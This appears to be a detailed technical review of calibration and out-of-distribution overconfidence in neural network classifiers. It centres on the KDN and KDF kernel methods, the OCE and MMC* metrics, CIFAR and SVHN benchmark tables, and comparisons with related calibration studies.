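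For the OOD test, Dey and colleagues rescale the data so that the farthest training point is at distance 1 from the origin. They then draw 1,000 points from each of a series of increasingly large circles and plot MMC against distance. They treat 0.5 as the correct MMC beyond distance 1. KDN and KDF were about as accurate as their parent models, and their probabilities were closer to the true ones. Their MMC fell to 0.5 outside the data. Versions that found the nearest polytope by straight-line distance did less well than those that used geodesic distance.

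The paper gives these results only as curves, but Dey and colleagues reported AUROC values for an earlier round with much smaller networks of ten units per layer. The OOD points came from the band between the original square and one five times as wide.

| Problem | Forest | KDF | Network | KDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian XOR | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| Spirals | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
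| Rings | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Sine and cosine | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Line and cubic | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.99 |

The networks' values are all below 0.5, so they were usually more confident on OOD points than on ID ones. On the rings, their ranking was almost perfectly reversed. The forests did better than the networks on every problem, but they too were worse than chance on the rings.

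Outside the square, the simulation has no ground truth, and 0.5 is right only if the equal-likelihood assumption behind OCE holds. In the problem with the line and the cubic, the point (1.5, 1.5) lies on the extended line, so anyone who expects the two curves to continue would confidently assign it to the line. Distance from the origin is also an imperfect measure of whether a point is OOD. The middle of the two rings contains no training points, but it counts as ID in the test.

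In the earlier version, Dey and colleagues also showed 150 participants recruited online plots of 100 points from the XOR or spiral problem and asked how likely a new point was to belong to a class. For points well outside the data, the average answer among the 126 participants who passed attention checks was about 0.5. This is some evidence that the target matches common sense, but the average would also be 0.5 if half the participants were sure of one class and half of the other.

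### A case where 0.5 is wrong

The sixth problem, Trunk, tests the effect of adding features. Both classes follow bell curves with variance 1 along each feature. Along feature i, one class is centred at 1/√i and the other at −1/√i, so each additional feature separates the classes less than the one before. The OOD points come from a sphere of radius 20. KDN and KDF handled additional features better with geodesic distance than with straight-line distance.

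With a single feature, Trunk is the earlier example of two bell curves, where the correct output far from the data has an OCE of almost 0.5. The problem remains with more features. If μ is the centre of the first class, the log odds of that class at x are 2μ · x. With two features, one class has a true probability above 99% on about 94% of the circle of radius 20, yet the ideal MMC in the test is still 0.5.

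Because the sphere's radius is fixed, the difficulty of the test also changes with the number of features. A typical training point is about 1.9 from the origin with two features and about 10.3 with 100. The sphere is more than ten times as far out as the data with two features, but only about twice as far with 100.

### Circles, rectangles and ellipses

For images, a front-end network turns each picture into a list of features, and KDN replaces the layers after it. The guarantee about distant inputs then concerns distance between feature lists, not pixels. KDN can still be confident about an unfamiliar picture if its features resemble those of the training pictures.

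Dey and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 2,000 circles and 2,000 rectangles, in grey on black backgrounds of 100 by 100 pixels. The circles had a radius of 10 pixels, the rectangles measured 20 by 50, and every shape had a brightness of 127 on a scale from 0 to 255. Three tests then changed the pictures gradually:

- The first varied the brightness of the shapes.
- The second blended a circle picture with a rectangle picture in changing proportions.
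- The third replaced the circle with an ellipse, keeping one half-axis at 10 pixels and varying the other from 0.01 to 40.

In all three, KDN's MMC fell as the pictures became less like the training data, while the parent stayed overconfident. The brightness test has the problem described earlier, that a dim circle is still a circle. An even blend contains both shapes, so a confidence of 0.5 is reasonable whether or not the classifier treats the picture as unfamiliar. Where the shapes don't overlap, blending also halves their brightness, so a fall in confidence could come from the mixing or the dimming. The ellipses fit OCE's purpose best, because a long ellipse is neither a circle nor a rectangle. At a half-axis of 10, the ellipse becomes a training circle, so high confidence is right.

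### Forty-five tabular datasets

OpenML-CC18 is a public collection of classification datasets in which each row is a case and each column is a feature. Dey and colleagues used 45 of them, leaving out datasets with categorical features or missing values, and one on which their parent models did no better than chance. They varied the number of training points and repeated each experiment ten times.

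They compared KDN and KDF with two established ways of calibrating ID predictions. Sigmoid regression passes the parent's scores through a fitted S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression uses a fitted step function that never decreases. For each method they calculated the improvement over the parent in classification error, ECE and OCE, and plotted the median and the middle half of the results across datasets.

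All four methods improved ECE by similar amounts at every sample size. On average, KDN and KDF had similar or better accuracy than their parent models, whereas sigmoid and isotonic regression usually reduced accuracy slightly. For OCE, the OOD points came from spheres with radii from 1 to 5, after the same rescaling as in the simulations. KDN and KDF had much better OCE than their parent models, while sigmoid and isotonic regression failed completely.

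That failure is unsurprising, because sigmoid and isotonic regression use only the parent's score. Suppose the parent scores both ordinary rows and points on a distant sphere at 0.999. If 97% of predictions with that score are right on held-out data, the calibrated confidence is about 0.97 for both. Dey and colleagues had no stronger method to compare against on tabular data. They say that the OOD methods they tested on photographs are designed specifically for images, and that the one tabular method they found detects OOD inputs without producing class probabilities.

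The probabilities from KDN and KDF must approach the priors far from the data, so their success on the outer spheres is also less informative than it looks. The test is more demanding near radius 1, where the probabilities may not yet be close to the priors.

Random points on a sphere are also a poor model of the unfamiliar cases that a classifier receives in use. In a medical table, age, weight and blood pressure are all positive. If preprocessing preserves the signs of ten such features, only one in 1,024 random directions from the origin makes all ten positive. The rest produce at least one impossible value, such as a negative age, which a simple range check would reject. A patient with a disease missing from the training data has plausible values in an unusual combination, perhaps well inside the sphere of radius 1. The results on spheres provide little information about confidence in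 such a case.

### An independent study of binary classifiers

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested six methods on artificial data with two classes and two features. KDN and KDF were not among them, so the study bears on the problem and on other remedies. Four of the methods use neural networks:

- an ensemble, which averages 20 networks
- a second ensemble, which pushes half of its networks towards each class
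- Monte Carlo dropout, which averages 200 runs of one network with randomly disabled units
- evidential deep learning, which trains a network to output a distribution over class probabilities

The other two are a Gaussian process, which bases its prediction on nearby training points, and a Dirichlet process mixture model, which estimates the joint distribution of features and labels. Each method outputs a class probability and an uncertainty about that probability.

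In the two main datasets, the classes are equally common and differ only in how far their points tend to lie from the origin. Few points are more than 30 from the origin. Grefsrud and colleagues trained each method on between 250 and 10,000 points, then tested it on ID points and on two OOD sets, one at distances of 80 to 120 and the other at 700 to 1,000.

All six methods were reasonably well calibrated on ID data. On the OOD sets, the ReLU networks usually gave one class a probability of almost 1 with an uncertainty of almost 0, which corresponds to an OCE of about 0.5. Averaging over networks did not reduce it. The main exception was evidential deep learning, whose probabilities on one dataset were erratic and centred on 0.9. The Gaussian process's probabilities stayed near 0.5 with high uncertainty, so its OCE would be close to 0. The mixture model's probabilities began near 0.5 but drifted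 towards 1 as the training set grew, which Grefsrud and colleagues suspect is a numerical error.

They also varied the size and training of the networks. Some settings gave less extreme OOD probabilities, but those networks had learned the ID task badly. Replacing ReLUs with tanh units, whose output cannot exceed 1, brought the OOD probabilities down to about 0.8. The uncertainties sometimes rose as they should, but not consistently across datasets and training sizes.

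As in the Trunk problem, the true probabilities favour one class far from the data. In the second dataset, the odds for the more spread-out class at distance r are e^(r/4)/8, so its probability is about 95% at a distance of 20 and above 99.99999% at 80. In the outer part of this dataset, the networks' extreme probabilities matched the true ones almost perfectly, while the cautious estimates of the Gaussian process and the mixture model were less well calibrated. Grefsrud and colleagues still prefer caution where there are no data, and point out that no method can both estimate frequencies without bias and return to 0.5 without observations.

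A third dataset removes this conflict by giving both classes the same distribution, so the right probability is 0.5 at every distance, without any assumption about OOD inputs. Far from the data, the probabilities from both ensembles and from Monte Carlo dropout varied greatly with the training settings and the direction. The Gaussian process and the mixture model stayed near 0.5. Evidential deep learning did too with suitable settings, but its estimated uncertainty about that value was almost zero, so it could not be used to recognise OOD inputs.

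## Image benchmarks

Dey and colleagues compare nine methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. All nine use the same image encoder, ViT-B16, a vision transformer that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The encoder had already been trained to classify ImageNet pictures, and Dey's group then fine-tuned it on one of the three datasets. They used 70% of the training data to fit each model and the other 30% to calibrate it.

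The OOD inputs came from the two remaining datasets and from noise images of 32 by 32 pixels in which every colour value is a random number between 0 and 1. This makes nine pairs of training set and OOD set. The researchers ran each experiment with five random seeds.

### The compared methods

- The parent model is the fine-tuned transformer without any further calibration.
- KDN replaces the transformer's last fully connected layers.
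- Isotonic and sigmoid regression adjust the parent's scores, as in the tabular experiments.
- ACET is the name of Hein and colleagues' training method that uses noise images.
- ODIN divides the logits by a large temperature and slightly alters each image to raise its top probability, a change that tends to have more effect on ID images than on OOD ones.
- Outlier exposure also trains the network on an additional set of OOD images.
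- Focal loss puts less weight on easy training images.
- Dual focal loss also takes into account how far the right class is ahead of the next most probable one.

### Similar accuracy, different confidence

The table shows results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from SVHN as the OOD inputs. The mean confidence on the house numbers is OCE plus the prior of 0.10.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | MMC* | OCE | Mean confidence on SVHN | AUROC |
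|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 98.06% | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| KDN | 97.45% | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| Isotonic | 98.16% | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Sigmoid | 98.10% | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| ACET | 98.23% | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| ODIN | 97.97% | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Outlier exposure | 97.94% | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
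| Focal loss | 94.79% | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Dual focal loss | 95.23% | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

All methods except the two focal losses have an accuracy between 97.45% and 98.23% and an ECE of at most 0.02, but their MMC* ranges from 0.65 to 0.97 and their OCE from 0.01 to 0.90. ACET has the highest accuracy, but its OCE of 0.90 is also the highest possible for ten classes.

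The parent is about as confident on the house numbers in SVHN as on the photographs it was trained to recognise. Its mean confidence on SVHN is 0.97, well above the 0.80 that Hein and colleagues measured for their older CIFAR-10 network. High accuracy and ImageNet pretraining did not prevent this overconfidence.

MMC* and OCE can also move in opposite directions, so a low value of one doesn't imply a low value of the other. Sigmoid regression lowered the parent's OCE on house numbers from 0.87 to 0.69 but raised its MMC* from 0.76 to 0.90.

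### Good detection with poor calibration

ACET and outlier exposure separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs almost equally well, with AUROC values of 0.98 and 0.99. But the mean confidence on house numbers is about 1.00 with ACET and 0.14 with outlier exposure. A user who reads confidence as a probability would completely trust ACET's predictions on house numbers.

Dey and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why they don't consider their work another OOD detection method. They compare detection to classification and calibration to regression, which predicts a number and is harder.

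They do not specify which score they used to compute AUROC. If it is confidence, ACET's result is possible but requires a very narrow separation between photographs and house numbers. Its OCE rounds to 0.90, so its mean confidence on house numbers is at least 0.995. Confidences of 0.9999 on photographs and 0.997 on house numbers would produce such a result. Only the few photographs that ACET misclassifies could often rank below house numbers.

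KDN's results suggest that the score may be something else. Detection studies often report the share of OOD inputs that a threshold accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. For KDN on house numbers, this share is 8%. It could be at most about 5% if the score were the confidence behind the other results, for the following reasons:

- KDN's accuracy is 0.9745 and its ECE is below 0.005, so its mean confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs is at least 0.9695.
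- The threshold that accepts 95% of the photographs must then be at least 0.39. If the least confident 5% were all below 0.39, the mean would be lower than 0.9695.
- KDN's mean confidence on house numbers is at most 0.115, and none can be below 0.10. If more than about 5% were above 0.39, the mean would exceed 0.115.

The detection results may therefore come from a different score or from different runs. The isotonic regression results on noise are also slightly inconsistent. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images and 12% of noise images implies an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.88, or about 0.84, but the reported value is 0.82. These discrepancies are small compared with the gap between ACET's AUROC and its OCE.

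ODIN's detection score must also differ from its reported confidence, at least if the detection score uses the high temperature that is usual for this method. If one of ten logits is 10 and the others are 0, a temperature of 1,000 gives a confidence of only 0.101. If all confidences were this low, OCE would be close to 0 and ECE would be about 0.88. ODIN's reported OCE of 0.87 and ECE of 0.02 must therefore come from a much lower temperature, so its poor OCE is weak evidence about the scores that ODIN normally uses to detect OOD inputs.

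### Confidence on errors

The next table gives the ID results for the other two training sets.

| Method | CIFAR-100: accuracy | ECE | MMC* | SVHN: accuracy | ECE | MMC* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 86.72% | 0.10 | 0.46 | 93.52% | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| KDN | 85.46% | 0.02 | 0.41 | 92.84% | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Isotonic | 85.33% | 0.04 | 0.65 | 93.64% | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Sigmoid | 86.61% | 0.02 | 0.45 | 93.65% | 0.06 | 0.78 |
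| ACET | 85.07% | 0.11 | 0.84 | 93.22% | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| ODIN | 86.56% | 0.04 | 0.77 | 93.52% | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Outlier exposure | 86.09% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 93.76% | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Focal loss | 79.37% | 0.07 | 0.46 | 60.39% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Dual focal loss | 80.81% | 0.02 | 0.55 | 61.02% | 0.07 | 0.41 |

Focal loss has the lowest MMC* in the experiment, 0.33 on SVHN, but it misclassifies almost 40% of the images, compared with 6.5% for the parent. This difference probably reflects unsuccessful training more than a general effect of focal loss. The network's MMC* is low because it has low confidence on nearly all inputs. It is also poor at detection, with an AUROC of 0.52 for both CIFAR datasets.

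Multiplying MMC* by the error rate corrects for this. The product below is the total confidence on errors per 100 test images, so lower is better.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1.5 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| KDN | 1.7 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Isotonic | 1.4 | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Sigmoid | 1.7 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| ACET | 1.5 | 12.5 | 6.0 |
| ODIN | 2.0 | 10.3 | 6.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 1.4 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
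| Focal loss | 2.9 | 9.5 | 13.1 |
| Dual focal loss | 3.3 | 10.6 | 16.0 |

Focal loss is now second to last on SVHN instead of first. KDN's advantage over its parent also shrinks. On CIFAR-10, KDN lowered MMC* from 0.76 to 0.65 but raised the number of errors per 10,000 photographs from 194 to about 255. Adding 61 errors with a mean confidence of 0.30 would lower MMC* to 0.65 even if the original errors kept their mean confidence of 0.76. This is probably not exactly what happened, because KDN changes every confidence, but the lower MMC* alone does not show that KDN became less confident on the parent's errors. KDN's MMC* on CIFAR-10 also varied between seeds, with a reported spread of 0.08.

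The SVHN result is better evidence for KDN. KDN made more errors than the parent there too, but the total confidence on errors fell from 5.3 to 4.5. Adding new errors cannot lower this total, so KDN must have reduced confidence on the parent's errors or corrected some of them.

### What ECE leaves open on CIFAR-100

The parent and ACET have nearly the same ECE on CIFAR-100, at 0.10 and 0.11, but MMC* suggests different causes. Overconfidence can add at most the error rate times MMC* to ECE. For the parent, this limit is 0.133 × 0.46, or about 0.06, so at least 0.04 of its ECE must come from underconfidence. The true amount is probably larger, because the parent could reach the limit only if nearly all its predictions at middling confidence were wrong.

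For ACET, the limit is 0.149 × 0.84, or about 0.13, which is more than its ECE. Overconfidence could therefore account for all of its miscalibration. The distinction matters in practice because a temperature below 1 would improve the calibration of an underconfident network but worsen that of an overconfident one.

ODIN's MMC* on SVHN is 0.97, while its classifier's accuracy is 93.52%. No other MMC* exceeds its classifier's accuracy, so only this one demonstrates overconfidence by itself.

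Dey and colleagues conclude from these results that pretrained vision transformers are already well calibrated on ID images, and that ACET, ODIN and outlier exposure make calibration worse. The results only partly support this. The parent's ECE is 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but 0.10 on CIFAR-100, where ODIN reduced it to 0.04 and outlier exposure to 0.03. Outlier exposure did not noticeably worsen ECE on any of the three datasets.

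### OCE on all nine pairs

The following table lists OCE values, with the training set first and the OOD set second in each row. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the mean confidence is OCE plus 0.01.

| Datasets | Parent | KDN | Isotonic | Sigmoid | ACET | ODIN | Outlier exposure | Focal | Dual focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
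| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-100, noise | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
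| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-100 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| SVHN, noise | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

KDN has the lowest OCE on five pairs and ties for the lowest on two more. ACET does better on the other two, both of which use noise as the OOD set. Averaged over all nine pairs, OCE is 0.09 for KDN, 0.16 for outlier exposure and 0.36 for the parent.

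Outlier exposure comes close to KDN on house numbers when trained on CIFAR-10, and on all three OOD sets when trained on SVHN. KDN leads most clearly when the training and OOD sets are the two CIFAR datasets, whose photographs look similar. When trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, KDN has an OCE of 0.12 and outlier exposure has 0.29.

ACET's results depend strongly on the type of OOD image. Its OCE is between 0.01 and 0.08 on noise, which resembles its additional training images, but higher than the parent's on all six pairs of real datasets. A test on noise alone would make ACET appear to solve OOD overconfidence because it would miss the increase on real images.

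On house numbers, the CIFAR-10 parent has a mean confidence of 0.97, while the CIFAR-100 parent has a mean confidence of only 0.21. Having a hundred classes instead of ten may contribute to the CIFAR-100 parent's lower confidence. That model is also underconfident on some of its own test photographs, so its low OCE does not necessarily mean that it distinguishes house numbers from in-distribution images.

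Isotonic regression more than doubled the CIFAR-100 parent's OCE on every OOD set, possibly because of how it handles many classes. The usual extension, one-vs-rest, fits a separate function for each class against all the others. Arad and Rosset write in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* that isotonic regression works well for two classes but often poorly when extended this way. CIFAR-100 has 500 training photographs per class, so using 30% of them would mean fitting each class's function with only 150 examples of that class. If the functions set many small probabilities to 0, rescaling the rest to sum to 1 would also raise the top probability.

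### Whether KDN's low OCE is built in

KDN and OCE both use the class priors as the target for OOD inputs. If another target were right for these inputs, such as high confidence for a CIFAR-100 photograph that resembles a CIFAR-10 class, OCE would not reveal KDN's error.

But the mathematical guarantee covers only the limit of infinite distance in feature space, and the table shows that real and artificial images can be far from that limit. For example, KDN trained on SVHN has an OCE of 0.12 on noise, which corresponds to a mean confidence of 0.22 on images with no content. So the OCE of 0.01 on house numbers for KDN trained on CIFAR-10 is an experimental result that does not follow from the design.

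A low OCE is also easier to achieve alone than together with a low ECE. Suppose someone used outlier exposure as a detector and output the priors for every image it rejected. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs, the detector accepts 1% of house numbers. OCE on house numbers would then be at most 0.01 × 0.90, or 0.009, about the same as KDN's. But the 5% of CIFAR-10 photographs it rejected would get a confidence of 0.10. If the network classified 98% of these correctly, their low confidence would add about 0.04 to ECE, whereas KDN's ECE rounds to 0.00. KDN's advantage over this combination would be its ID calibration. Dey and colleagues discuss such a combination but do not include one in the benchmark.

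Their objection that a detector switches abruptly to the priors can also apply to KDN, which can switch almost as abruptly when there are many features. An example is a Gaussian over 100 features with a standard deviation of 0.1 along each, in a polytope that contains one of 35,000 training points. The example uses the settings of the tabular experiments but leaves out borrowed labels. A typical point drawn from this Gaussian is about 10 standard deviations from its centre, because the squared distances along 100 features add up.

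| Distance from centre, in standard deviations | Weight on the polytope's class proportions |
|---|---|
| 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 16.0 | 0.90 |
| 16.3 | 0.10 |
| 20.0 | 0.00 |

Nearly all of the change from the polytope's class proportions to the priors happens within 0.3 standard deviations. If the standard deviation along each feature were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the Gaussian would be so low that even the typical point at a distance of 10 would get a weight of almost 0. KDN would then output the priors for ordinary photographs too.

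When the group presented the work, they received a related objection that most points drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell far from its centre, so a low density does not necessarily mean that an input is OOD. They reply that the shell's volume is irrelevant because KDN uses the density at a single point, which is highest at the centre. This is true of the calculation, but typical ID points may still get too little density. KDN's good ECE shows that its Gaussians suited these three datasets, but not how gradually confidence changes between ID and OOD images.

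KDN improves OCE but is also less accurate than its parent, by 0.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.7 on SVHN and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it makes 31% more errors. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often a classifier receives OOD inputs and how harmful its errors are.

### Uneven baselines

ACET and ODIN often have a higher OCE than the untreated parent, which raises doubts about how well they were set up. Dey and colleagues reply that both methods depend heavily on the network architecture, the test sets and the OOD images used for training. They used the OOD training images that each method's inventors chose, and cite earlier work that also found inconsistent performance across datasets. This dependence would explain the poor results, but it also means that ACET or ODIN might do much better if tuned for this transformer.

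The benchmarks also leave out temperature scaling and KCal. Temperature scaling is simple and had worked well for Guo and colleagues. It would be particularly interesting on CIFAR-100, where the parent is underconfident and needs a temperature below 1, which would also raise OOD confidence. KCal is an earlier kernel-based method that calibrates the probabilities of all classes. *Taking a Step Back with KCal* presents it as an alternative to methods that lack theoretical guarantees, reduce accuracy or calibrate only the predicted class. KDN also uses kernels and loses some accuracy, so a direct comparison would show whether that loss is avoidable.

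Outlier exposure was the strongest competitor, but it needs additional OOD images. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark of 35 methods from OOD detection and related fields, concluded that extra data seemed unnecessary or required further study. It also found that methods applied after training were generally no worse than the alternatives. Those conclusions concern detection, and the extra images may matter more for OCE because training on them directly teaches the network to output equal probabilities. For CIFAR-10, outlier exposure reduced OCE on house numbers from 0.87 to 0.04, even though the parent's AUROC was already 0.88.

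KDN ran in a few minutes on a laptop's processor, as did isotonic and sigmoid regression. Outlier exposure took about an hour on graphics processors, ODIN six hours and ACET two days. These times come from a single implementation of each method, but KDN does have the practical advantage of not retraining the encoder.

### Scale and replication

All three datasets consist of small images, and none has more than 100 classes. Dey and colleagues defend the choice by citing researchers who count these datasets among the hardest ID and OOD pairs. They acknowledge that the full ImageNet collection would require too much computation for their current implementation. Comparing every pair of training images takes about 1.25 billion comparisons for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and about 100 trillion for ImageNet's 14 million.

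Running the comparisons in parallel has already cut the time from days to minutes, and applying KDN only to the last layers has reduced the size of the model it has to handle by about 90%. One proposal for larger datasets is to merge nearby polytopes, which would leave fewer Gaussians to store. Each Gaussian would then cover more varied images, and the effect on ECE and OCE is unknown.

No independent group appears to have repeated the KDN experiment, although the code is public. The closest recent work, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), instead compared OOD detection methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and other image datasets, using convolutional networks and a fine-tuned vision transformer. Its main measures summarise how errors accumulate as a user accepts more predictions, starting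 with the highest-scoring ones. Like AUROC, these measures depend only on the order of the scores, so they cannot confirm or contradict the OCE results.

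## Measurements on other models

Researchers had measured confidence on errors and on OOD inputs for years before Dey and colleagues named MMC* and OCE. These earlier studies cover many more kinds of network and data, but some average over different inputs than MMC* and OCE do, and many report calibration error instead of confidence.

### Early figures for errors and OOD inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using confidence to detect both errors and OOD inputs. They also reported each network's mean confidence on the test inputs it misclassified, which is MMC* under another name.

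| Task | Classes | Error rate | Mean confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 1.7% | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5.0% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20.7% | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 11.9% | 0.74 |
| Newsgroup posts, by subject | 15 | 7.3% | 0.53 |
| Words in newspaper text, by part of speech | 45 | 3.7% | 0.71 |
| Words in tweets, by part of speech | 25 | 12.6% | 0.69 |

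Hendrycks and Gimpel cite these means as evidence that softmax probabilities are misleading when taken at face value. But every mean is below the network's accuracy, so a perfectly calibrated network could have produced it. Film reviews have only two classes, so confidence on them cannot fall below 0.5, and their mean of 0.74 is less extreme than it looks beside the 0.66 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

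The confidence on OOD images is an average over a whole dataset of scenes, characters or random noise. Subtracting the largest class prior (about 0.11 for MNIST) from this average gives the OCE in the last column.

| Training set | OOD images | Mean confidence | OCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 0.56 | 0.55 |
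| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| MNIST | Handwritten characters | 0.86 | about 0.75 |
| MNIST | Printed characters | 0.92 | about 0.81 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 0.91 | about 0.80 |

The CIFAR-100 network was more confident on noise than on its own errors. Confidence still separated the CIFAR photographs from other inputs well, with an AUROC of 0.95 for CIFAR-10 photographs against scenes and 0.88 for CIFAR-100 photographs against noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore recommended confidence as a baseline for detection but warned against reading it as a probability.

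Some of the text data do not suit OCE because the classifier's labels still apply to them. The film-review classifier had a mean confidence of 0.62 on product reviews, but a product review is still positive or negative. The newspaper tagger had a mean confidence of 0.93 on blog posts, whose words still have a part of speech. High confidence may be justified on these inputs, and only a comparison with accuracy could show whether it is.

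### New ages, breeds and species

Li and Hoiem (2020), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, made that comparison for images. Their unfamiliar images belong to the training classes but come from groups missing from the training data. They excluded inputs with no valid label, such as a picture of a pizza shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The networks were ResNet-18s. The table gives results before any calibration, averaged over all test images of each kind, whether or not the network classified them correctly.

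| Task | Unfamiliar images | Error, familiar | Error, unfamiliar | ECE, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from faces | Under 18 or over 59 | 2.8% | 14.7% | 0.013 | 0.109 |
| Cat or dog | New breeds | 1.6% | 9.5% | 0.010 | 0.078 |
| Four groups of animals | New species | 10.4% | 29.1% | 0.048 | 0.187 |

Errors and calibration error both rose sharply. The changes were much smaller on a fourth task, recognising objects in two similar photo collections, where ECE rose from 0.005 to 0.010.

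Li and Hoiem also measured E99, the error rate among predictions with at least 99% confidence. E99 resembles the measure of Mackowiak and colleagues, but it uses a lower threshold and doesn't divide by the allowed error rate. These predictions were 12 times as likely to be wrong on faces from the unfamiliar age groups as on faces from the familiar ones.

OCE would be misleading here, as it is for blurred photographs of trucks. The animal classifier got 70.9% of the unfamiliar animals right, so even perfectly calibrated confidence would give an OCE of 0.46 with four equally common classes.

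Temperature scaling reduced ECE by a smaller proportion on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. For the gender classifier, it lowered ECE from 0.013 to 0.004 on familiar faces and from 0.109 to 0.087 on unfamiliar ones. Li and Hoiem chose the temperature using familiar images, and a higher one would have suited the unfamiliar images better. Averaging ten networks and applying temperature scaling worked best overall, with an ECE of 0.077 on the unfamiliar faces.

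### Whether accurate models are better calibrated

Guo and colleagues found that newer, more accurate networks were worse calibrated than old ones. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured the ECE of 180 models from 16 families on the ImageNet test photographs and on shifted versions, including corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of the same classes.

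Several of the most accurate families, including vision transformers, were also among the best calibrated. Within most families, though, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated after temperature scaling had removed general over- or underconfidence. On heavily corrupted images, larger models were usually better calibrated.

The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences in calibration between model families. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of BiT, a family of ResNets, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. For one model size, ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. They suspect architecture matters more.

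*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found the opposite relation between accuracy and calibration when it compared three recent image models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet. The recent models were more accurate but had higher ECE because they were underconfident.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
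| Vision transformer | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every level, its mean confidence was about 0.77. Dey and colleagues' parent transformer was also underconfident on CIFAR-100. Neither result fits a general rule that networks are overconfident on ID images.

Underconfidence can make a model look robust. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the same classes, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. On corrupted photographs, the recent models' ECE also fell as the corruption worsened. If corruption reduced ConvNeXt's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.77 while its confidence stayed at 0.77, its ECE could drop to almost 0. Hekler and colleagues likewise attribute the improvement to confidence rising relative to accuracy, which partly offsets the initial underconfidence.

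Correcting the underconfidence on clean images removes this margin. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest.

The pattern also depends on the data. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the architectures on ultrasound scans, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. The convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers on all four. When the researchers corrupted the skin photographs, ECE rose with the error rate for the recent models too. They conclude that the robustness seen on ImageNet comes from training, especially pretraining on large amounts of similar data.

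### Why a correlation is not a measurement

Any correlation between accuracy and ECE is partly due to how ECE is calculated. Three classifiers whose confidence is always 1, with accuracies of 80%, 90% and 99%, have ECE values of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.01. Their ECE falls as accuracy rises, although MMC* is 1 for all three.

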